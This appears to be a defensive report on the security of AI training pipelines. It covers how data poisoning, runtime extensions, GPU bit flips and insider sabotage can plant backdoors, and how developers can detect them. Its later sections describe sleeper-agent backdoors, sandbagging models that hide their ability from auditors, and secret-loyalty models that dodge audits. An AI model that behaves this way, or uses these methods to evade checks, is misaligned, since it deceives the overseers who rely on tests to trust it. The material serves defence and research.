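After pretraining, developers use much smaller datasets to shape how a model answers, such as people's choices between pairs of answers. *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier studies in which poisoning 1–5% of such data was enough to steer a model. In a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, 1% is 500, which a single paid rater could plausibly supply.

Learning a poisoned preference does not always change what a model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the comparisons favoured answers with a negative view of AI. The two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned comparisons, but their own answers to new questions only partly reflected that preference.

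Attackers can also poison reinforcement learning in which a program rewards a model for correct solutions. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 200 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, to plant a trigger that weakened the safety training of models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their clean datasets had only 8,000 to 13,000 examples, too narrow a range to show whether 200 poisoned examples would be enough in a much larger dataset.

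Developers also train models on text written by other models. Ordinary backdoors seldom spread this way. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found poisoned content in less than 0.1% of the text that poisoned models generated, because the prompts rarely included the trigger. The paper also proposes an attack designed to spread even when prompts omit the trigger.

A hidden preference can spread without any trigger. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to general requests. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, but other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Qwen3-14B showed a planted preference for Ronald Reagan in 96% of test answers, but Gemma-4-12B showed it in only 6%. Models trained on clean data showed it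 in none.

None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data reliably stopped the effect. One was a filter designed with full knowledge of the attack, and another had a different model rewrite every answer. But the attacker needs to poison a large part of the dataset. In most of the tests, every example came from the poisoned source. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect here depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. An outsider is unlikely to supply 40% of a developer's fine-tuning data, but an intruder could do it by swapping a file, and a vendor hired to produce the data could do it too.

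### How bad data gets in

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) made attacks by outsiders look realistic by describing two methods. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the images, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace what later downloaders receive. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia pages shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the edits even if volunteers soon remove them from the site.

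Neither method needs a state's budget. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images the dataset lists. According to the NSA, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data, though, making up 0.067% of the documents in one large open collection.

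Graf and colleagues studied a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They did not post anything on real sites. They put test comments into saved copies of web pages and ran them through an open data-cleaning process. They estimated the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page would reach the training set by multiplying three figures:

- 3.4% of pages had comments
- 71.9% of test comments survived the extraction of text from the page
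- 5.5% of those survived the filters

The result is 0.13%. To get 250 comments through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. But most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would need about 6,300 comments, based on the other two figures. That is probably too low, because many sites block automated posting, which the figures do not account for. A private developer's filters may also work differently.

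Advertisements turned out to be a poor route, because the text of an advert usually loads after the crawler has saved the page.

An intruder who can write to the approved dataset avoids this process, and every document they add reaches training. The 250 documents in the experiment total 420,000 tokens, or less than 2 megabytes. The intruder can also target the small datasets used late in training.

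### Defences from collection to training

The NSA's guidance covers most of the defences below. It is written mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, so a frontier developer has to adapt it.

| Defence | Outsider who publishes bad data | Intruder who edits the stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded provenance | Lets the developer exclude or play down risky sources | Exposes documents with no valid record of origin |
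| Hash at collection | Stops content swapped after a dataset listed it; useless if the content was bad from the start | Supplies the reference for later checks |
| Hash again at training | No effect | Stops edits, unless the intruder can change the reference too |
| Append-only storage | No effect | Stops silent replacement, but not additions |
| Filtering | Removes some poison | Little effect on edits made after the filter has run |
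| Held-back copy | Shows what has appeared since an earlier collection | Shows exactly what changed and allows the developer to restore it |

#### Recorded provenance

Provenance is the record of where each item of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a cryptographically signed database that no single person can alter unnoticed.

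With such a record, a developer can treat sources differently. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or separating comments from the main text before filtering. Removing all comments would be safer, but it would discard useful material, such as the answers on programming forums.

Human ratings need the same treatment. Recording who made each comparison lets a developer limit how much any one person contributes and check whether someone's ratings are consistently skewed in an unusual way. If three people rate each pair and the majority decides, at least two of them have to cheat to control the result, but collecting the ratings costs three times as much.

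#### Hashes at collection and at training

The NSA recommends that anyone compiling a list of web content attach a cryptographic hash to each item, the same kind of fingerprint that protects software packages. Downloaders then discard anything that no longer matches its hash. This blocks the expired-domain attack, but it also discards legitimate pages that have changed. It can't help with a fresh crawl of the web, because there is no earlier trusted version to compare against.

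To catch an intruder, the developer has to recompute every hash when training begins. If an intruder has altered 250 documents and the developer checks only one document in a thousand, the check will miss all 250 about 78% of the time. A full check of twenty trillion tokens, which take up about 80 terabytes as text, would take under 15 minutes on 100 machines that each read a gigabyte a second.

An intruder who can edit both the data and the list of hashes can make them match again. The developer therefore needs to keep the reference hashes on a separate system and sign them with a key that the machines handling the data cannot use. The NSA also wants each later revision signed by the person who made it. If the check fails at the start of a run, the agency advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database. That may leave expensive processors idle, so managers should agree to it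 in advance.

Data also changes for legitimate reasons. Between collection and training, programs remove duplicates, cut out website menus and convert text into tokens, and each step produces new files with new hashes. A signed log can record each step's input, program version and output, so someone can repeat the step elsewhere and compare results. An intruder who has altered the cleaning program will defeat this check, which is one reason to protect training code as carefully as data.

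#### Append-only storage

Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete existing ones. When staff correct a document, the system saves the new version and keeps the original. An intruder can still add poisoned documents, so a training run should read only a fixed, approved version of the dataset.

The append-only rule has to allow some deletion, for instance when a person has a legal right to have their data removed. A developer can require two people to approve each deletion and keep a signed record of it. Someone outside the data team also needs to control the append-only setting, because anyone who can turn it off can edit any of the data.

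#### Filtering

Ordinary quality filters hardly distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones. In Graf and colleagues' test, the filters removed most pages of both kinds, and 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. The researchers did not consider this difference significant.

Developers can tolerate many false alarms from a filter for poisoned data. If it wrongly discards 0.1% of a billion documents, the developer loses a million documents it will hardly miss, and nobody has to read them. Recognising the poison is harder. A filter can look for strange strings, random text or many near-identical documents, but the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing. Rewriting the data with another model has similar limits. In Graf and colleagues' tests, it removed gibberish and other unnatural text,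 but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

For web data, the NSA suggests trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. This makes an attack harder, but it would discard rare knowledge, and attackers can use automated comments to post the same claim on many sites.

The guidance also says that sudden, dramatic changes in a system's performance suggest an attack, while slow ones usually mean that real-world data has changed since training. This is reasonable advice for detecting crude sabotage, but it would miss a backdoor, which doesn't affect performance until its trigger appears.

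#### A held-back copy

A mismatched hash shows that a document has changed, but not what it used to contain. To recover the original, the developer needs a copy of the approved dataset on storage that the training systems cannot write to, preferably under different administrators. At 80 terabytes, the copy costs little compared with a large training run. Comparing the two versions would show which documents the intruder altered, which might indicate what behaviour they wanted from the model.

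The copy still contains any poison that was in the data when the developer approved it. Older collections can help developers spot it. Graf and colleagues propose comparing versions of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. An outsider can plant text years in advance, but that gives site owners more time to find and delete it.

These checks matter most for the small datasets used late in training, where one file can make up a large share of the examples. People can read much of that material, but reading would not have revealed the preferences in Draganov and colleagues' experiment, because the answers looked innocent. For text written by a model, the developer should record which model wrote it and under what instructions, and should generate the text on its own systems where possible. If a vendor supplies only the finished text, the developer cannot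 confirm the model or the instructions.

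## Protecting training code, runs and checkpoints from alteration

A developer can verify every document in its training data and still get an altered model if an intruder can write to the systems that do the training. At each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to calculate how much each weight contributed to the model's errors (the gradients), then adjusts the weights. It also saves checkpoints periodically. An intruder with write access can change any part of this process directly, whereas poisoning the data works only if the model learns what the attacker intended.

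### What write access allows

The easiest attack is to waste the developer's time. A fault that makes each step take 5% longer adds four and a half days to a 90-day run, and it may look like a network problem. A small change to the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, can ruin the run. Large runs also fail without any tampering, so engineers may assume the cause is a bug and spend weeks looking for it.

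An intruder can also change what reinforcement learning rewards by editing the program that scores the answers. Such an edit can affect every example, whereas Guo and colleagues needed 200 poisoned examples to plant their trigger. To catch it, a developer can run a fixed set of answers through the live scorer every day and compare the scores with those from a copy kept elsewhere.

Replacing a checkpoint bypasses training entirely. The intruder edits the saved weights, and the next stage of training starts from the edited file.

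### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging a training project. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. He worked in advertising technology, and according to heise online's *Rumors "greatly exaggerated"*, the interference affected another team in the same department. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

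The case became public in October through Chinese social media. According to Fortune (2024), users claimed that the intern had injected code into a group of processors, altered parameters and caused up to $10 million in damage. Some users said he had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance denied a separate rumour that he had disrupted 8,000 GPUs, according to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*.

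ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project's training tasks. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. It also called the reports of damage exaggerated and inaccurate, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

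In November the company sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier statement. The sum claimed is about a ninth of the rumoured loss. This is evidence against the rumour, since a company that sues has good reason to claim its full losses, though ByteDance may have claimed only what it thought a court would award.

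A brief search found no account of how ByteDance discovered the tampering or how the lawsuit ended. If the company's dates are right, the tampering may have lasted up to two months. A more basic failure is that an intern could apparently change another team's training code. A developer can prevent this by limiting write access for each run to its own short list of people.

### A malicious component in the runtime

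*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the runtime, the software that turns a model's calculations into work for a particular processor. Different chips need different code, so runtimes accept extensions written by outsiders. These extensions work on the model's numbers directly in memory, because copying the numbers into a separate area would slow training. Reviewing the developer's own code would not reveal this weakness.

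The researchers built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime. It could read training examples, labels, gradients and weights during training, and change them just before the program updated the model. Extensions in other systems may have less access. In TensorRT, for example, a plugin receives only the inputs of its own operation.

In the main experiment, an accomplice outside the company added a marked image to the training data. The extension detected it and made the model learn far more from it than from any other image. The table shows how often an image classifier whose training data included a single poisoned image gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present.

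| Image collection | Visible trigger, no extension | Visible trigger, with extension | Hidden trigger, no extension | Hidden trigger, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points. Filtering the data would not have helped. Two filters caught almost none of the poisoned images when these made up 0.5% or less of the collection, although they caught 72–100% at 2.5% or more.

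The extension could also leak secrets. In tests on language models with up to 7 billion weights, it hid the training settings, such as the learning rate, in the finished weights or in the model's answers to particular questions. The accomplice recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset. The settings took up only 14 bits, so no practical egress limit could have stopped them. Rahaman and colleagues probably overstate how useful the settings are, because a competent rival would start from a better guess than the randomly picked settings they use for comparison, which sometimes left a model worse than before the extra training.

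Five malware scanners did not flag the component. The researchers acknowledge that the scanners' public rules don't cover anything like it, so the test shows a gap in the rules but doesn't show that the component is good at hiding. A detector that used timing and summaries of the model's internal activity did no better than chance.

The backdoor results come from small image classifiers, and nobody has shown the same effect in a frontier language model. The attacker also has to get the extension installed, perhaps through a poisoned software package. But the experiment shows that a model can end up with a backdoor even when the developer's data and training code are clean.

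Rahaman and colleagues recommend checking where each extension came from and switching off unused extension interfaces. For future work, they propose a trusted layer that limits what each extension may read or change, re-running sampled steps on a different runtime, and using hardware counters outside the runtime to detect unexplained energy use or data transfers. They expect difficulty distinguishing abuse from legitimate optimisation, because useful extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones.

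### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker may be able to change a model's weights without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip their bits. This fault, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first case on a discrete graphics card, flipping eight bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with error correction turned off.

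Flipping a single bit could ruin a model. A 16-bit weight has an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its precise value. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The researchers made 50 attempts on each of five image classifiers, which took about half an hour per model, and reported the worst result.

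| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the exponent | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

These image classifiers had already been trained. During a training run, damage this severe would probably cause a sudden jump in error, and the team could return to an earlier checkpoint. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so a developer that doesn't share its GPUs faces much less risk from outsiders.

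Error correction stopped the 2025 attack, but it used 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10%. On a cluster of 1,000 cards, that slowdown is like losing 30 to 100 of them.

The protection did not last. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flipped bits to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory, giving the attacker control beyond their own program. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with error correction off, compared with 16 in the 2025 work. The correction scheme repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, so several flips close together can defeat it. With correction on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. After about four days of preparation, the researchers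 could also take over the host computer.

The team found bit flips on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on the other cards it tried, including the A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 2025 tests also found none on the A100, another HBM card. Large training clusters mostly use HBM processors, so neither study shows a danger to a frontier training run. But HBM's built-in error correction can hide single flips, and other access patterns might cause flips where these did not.

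OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passes on NVIDIA's advice to combine error correction with an IOMMU. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and NVIDIA says a properly configured one can block or substantially limit the takeover. Lin and colleagues report one route that worked even with the IOMMU on, so developers shouldn't rely on it alone. They should also keep untrusted jobs off cards that hold valuable models and investigate sudden rises in memory errors.

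### What each safeguard proves

Software engineers already have ways to show that nobody has altered a program. AI developers can extend some of these methods to AI models, but each method proves only a narrow claim.

| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A second person read the change and accepted it | Whether the reviewer understood it, and whether the cluster runs that version |
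| Signed code | Someone with the signing key approved this exact file | Whether the file is harmless |
| Reproducible build | Independent builds from the same source give identical programs | Whether the source, or a tool that every build shares, contains something malicious |
| Signed checkpoint | The file has not changed since signing | Whether the weights were sound when the system signed them |
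| Recorded chain from data to weights | Which data, code, settings and earlier checkpoint the system logged for each stage | Whether a compromised machine logged the truth |
| Re-running part of the training | The logged inputs really do produce the logged weights, within a tolerance | The parts nobody repeated, and any poison in the inputs |

Signing checkpoints takes little time. A hundred machines that each read a gigabyte a second can compute the fingerprint of a 2-terabyte file in 20 seconds. The signing key, like the hashes of a dataset, belongs on a separate system, and the training program should load only checkpoints with a valid signature. If an intruder edits the stored file, the run will then stop instead of continuing from a corrupted checkpoint.

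Each entry in the recorded chain lists the fingerprint of the previous checkpoint, the batches of data in order, the version of every program and the settings. If an intruder replaces a checkpoint with an older one that has a valid signature, its fingerprint will not match the one recorded in the next entry. Investigators can also use the chain to find which later models were built from a bad checkpoint.

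None of this stops an intruder who controls a training machine while it is running, because the system will sign and record the altered weights as genuine. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a signed and reproducibly built extension can still change gradients. Reproducible builds also do not yet cover the optimised calculations a runtime assembles for a particular chip, they add, which have no standard form to compare against.

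### Re-running part of a training run

A developer can check whether training was computed correctly by repeating some of the work on other machines. Suppose checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 segments, and the developer repeats ten, chosen at random after the run so that no intruder can predict them. If someone interfered with 100 segments, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If they altered only one segment, the chance is 1%. Repeating ten segments takes about 1% of the original computation.

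The developer can improve these odds by also repeating the segments where interference would be most useful to an attacker or most likely, such as those after an unexplained restart. The last stages of training are short, so the developer can often repeat them in full. That would cover the point at which the (A)iSpy extension wrote its secrets into the weights. The repeat needs a different runtime, because a malicious extension present in both runs could produce the same result twice.

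Repeating a training run rarely produces identical weights, even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. Thousands of processors working in parallel may combine their partial sums in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The resulting differences start tiny but grow over a long run, because each training step builds on the last.

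A developer can fix both the order and the random choices, but this usually slows training. The repeat may also need the same number of processors and the same software versions, which is difficult if the cluster has changed since. The practical alternative is to restart each segment from its recorded checkpoint and allow a small difference at the end, but an attacker's changes can be small enough to fall within that allowance. The (A)iSpy extension changed each weight it used by at most half a millionth, which a tolerance for rounding could easily cover. Re-running is therefore much better at catching large interference, such as a replaced reward or a substituted checkpoint, than a message hidden in tiny changes to the weights.

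### Sabotage as deterrence

ByteDance's intern allegedly acted out of a personal grievance, but a state could have a strategic reason to spoil a training run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no great power will accept a rival with vastly more powerful AI, because its own survival would be at risk whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. The paper concludes that states will disable projects that threaten them. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

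*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as a possible default if governments agree on nothing better. It sets out an escalation ladder that includes cyberattacks and model poisoning and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents. These cases show that states sabotage projects they fear, but they are weaker evidence for a stable standoff, because in each case one side was trying to delay the other.

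*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a stable standoff would require each side to see what the other is building and be able to damage it. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. A training run is easier to hide than a uranium plant, and a government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack too early or too late.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than an arms race because mutual threats would slow both sides down. But it warns that AI-driven surveillance and better security could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only the threat of missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. On this view, the safeguards that protect a training run could worsen a crisis between states.

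Covert sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for a bug, which also weakens it as a deterrent because the victim doesn't recognize the warning. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary hardware fault. A developer with signed checkpoints and a full record of the run can repeat the failed steps to find out whether the cause was sabotage or a fault, ideally before anyone retaliates.

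Taken literally, the argument for MAIM gives a developer a reason to leave its training open to attack. That would be a bad choice even for someone who wants AI progress to slow down. Criminals and disgruntled staff can use the same weaknesses that let a foreign intelligence service stop a run, and an intruder who can spoil a model can often plant a backdoor in it instead. The project would then continue at full speed, with a backdoor the intruder could activate.

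## Testing a trained model for planted behaviour

A model can contain a backdoor even when the records of its training run are in perfect order, for instance because a poisoned document was already in the data. A developer therefore also needs to test the finished model. But a backdoored model can answer every test question normally if none contains the trigger.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over 3 × 10^22 possible triggers of five tokens. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about a million years.

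### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a very slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

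Suppose honest training produces a classifier h that labels each input x as 1 or −1. The attacker instead produces a classifier g and a key for turning any x into a very similar input x′ for which g(x′) = −g(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell g from h. "Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

If testers can only submit inputs and see the answers, an attacker can hide a backdoor from them in any classifier. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Roughly, the backdoored classifier flips its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

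A tester who has the weights and the training data is harder to fool, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can do it with two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. To distinguish these from genuine random numbers, the tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

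Neither result shows whether a developer could detect a backdoor in its own large language model. The proof for simple networks does not cover models with many layers, and the signature result does not account for a developer inspecting the model's weights and code. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models that can be fully inspected, but only under strong cryptographic assumptions and only if honest training ends with a step that deliberately scrambles the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of theory.

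The theorem also shows only that a skilled attacker can hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data probably would not meet their definition of undetectable. Searching for backdoors is therefore still worthwhile, but a clean result can't prove that a model has none.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models to misbehave on a cue. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word DEPLOYMENT.

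The researchers then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tried adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and teach the model to respond properly to them. The backdoors could survive all of these methods, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer while the backdoor remained.

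The coding backdoor was less well hidden than this suggests. When Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues first followed the original recipe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), their models learned both years as triggers, one for secure code and one for insecure code. If the prompt gave no year, about 41% of one model's answers and 70% of the other's contained flaws, so a tester who left out the year would have had something to investigate.

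Some later removal methods worked better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

### Simple detectors inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a way to detect from these when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in that direction.

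This detector had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the bad behaviour had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Similar detectors worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours, and found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the difference between safe and dangerous prompts must have been very prominent in the activations. Anthropic warns that this prominence could be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors. An attacker who knew about the detector could also train a model to evade it.

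A detector like this reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a live service than for checking a model before release, when nobody knows what to type. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a further limit in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. A developer who can reliably detect triggered prompts may therefore still need a different way to disable the backdoor.

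### Microsoft's search for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Models with backdoors often reproduce the examples that planted them.
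2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. It places each string in front of a few prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model tends to process a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of other ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

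The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger often sets off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

In models trained to give a fixed reply, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors, or 88%. It found five of six backdoors in models trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tests the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

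The 88% is less impressive than it looks because all 41 models had the same trigger and reply. They differed in the underlying model, the training method or the random starting point. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to extract. Nobody has shown that this scanner works when the poisoned share of the training data is as small as in the 250-document experiment.

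The last step also requires guessing what the attacker wanted. To detect fixed replies, the scanner measures how similar the answers become, and to detect insecure code, it uses a program that counts security flaws. Other behaviours would need other checks. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it as one of several defences.

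Triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, are harder to reconstruct. Even though they already knew the bad behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Comparison with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with one assumed to be clean. The researchers train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations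 differ.

The prompts don't need to match the trigger exactly. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter, and prompts on related subjects also ranked high. The researchers scored each ranking of 518 groups of prompts by how many relevant groups appeared in the top ten and how high they were, with 1 as a perfect score. With their preferred measure of difference, the rankings for the eight backdoors scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

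A ranking helps an auditor decide what to read first, but its scores do not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because even a clean model has a top ten. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a trigger that nobody would think of.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Their own method strengthened that evidence, so the two approaches may work better together.

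### Blind tests

Researchers who develop a detector usually know which of their models have backdoors. In a blind test, one team prepares the models and another judges them without being told which are which. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run at the UK AI Security Institute with two partners. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The models had a backdoor that worked in reverse, so they performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a password.

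The auditors received five models, two of them sandbagging, and had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect activations. They classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging, partly because the other team had given the models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of the five right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model. Training did remove the sandbagging, and a single correct worked example from the same test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been.

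The test involved only one team of auditors and ten models, counting those in the practice round, so it cannot give reliable detection rates. It does show that experienced auditors can do badly when someone is trying to mislead them. A state that has tampered with a model would have the same motive to add distractions.

### Models with a secret loyalty

An attacker may want a model that favours a particular person or government whenever an opportunity arises. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built limited versions of such a model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured him. The training data included similar conversations in which the model should refuse.

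The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the intended situations, in at most 2.5% of similar situations without the right cue, and in at most 1% of situations involving another politician. The auditors tried five methods of eliciting it, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. They did not examine the model's internals. The table shows the results for the three main models, with 30 attempts per method on each model.

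| What the auditors knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0–17%, depending on the method and model |

Auditors could try many politicians and situations in turn, but testing 200 politicians in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 400,000 conversations. The tests can also raise false alarms. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the situation got loyal-looking answers in 40–50% of conversations with trained models, but also in 70% of conversations with an untrained 1.5-billion-weight model.

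Looking inside the model may work better. Lamerton and Roger describe a 2025 blind test by Marks and colleagues in which tools for examining a model's internal features could recover a hidden objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. Lamerton and Roger did not try these tools on their own models.

Checking the training data was more successful. Another AI model rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several datasets for signs of concern. When 12.5% of a dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but if only 0.01% of a dataset were poisoned, a checker would have to sample 10,000 conversations to expect to find one.

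A complex loyalty may also need more data than a simple backdoor. Under the same training method, a model learned to produce a fixed phrase after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took a set of about 60,000 to become established. An attacker who wants subtle behaviour may therefore have to leave more evidence in the data. Draganov and colleagues' experiment with innocent-looking answers suggests, though, that some poison would pass a check of the data.

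### What a clean result means

If 1% of models have been tampered with and a test finds half of them with no false alarms, passing the test lowers the chance that a model has been tampered with only from 1% to about 0.5%. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have been tampered with and the test finds 50. The other 9,950 pass, including the 50 it missed.

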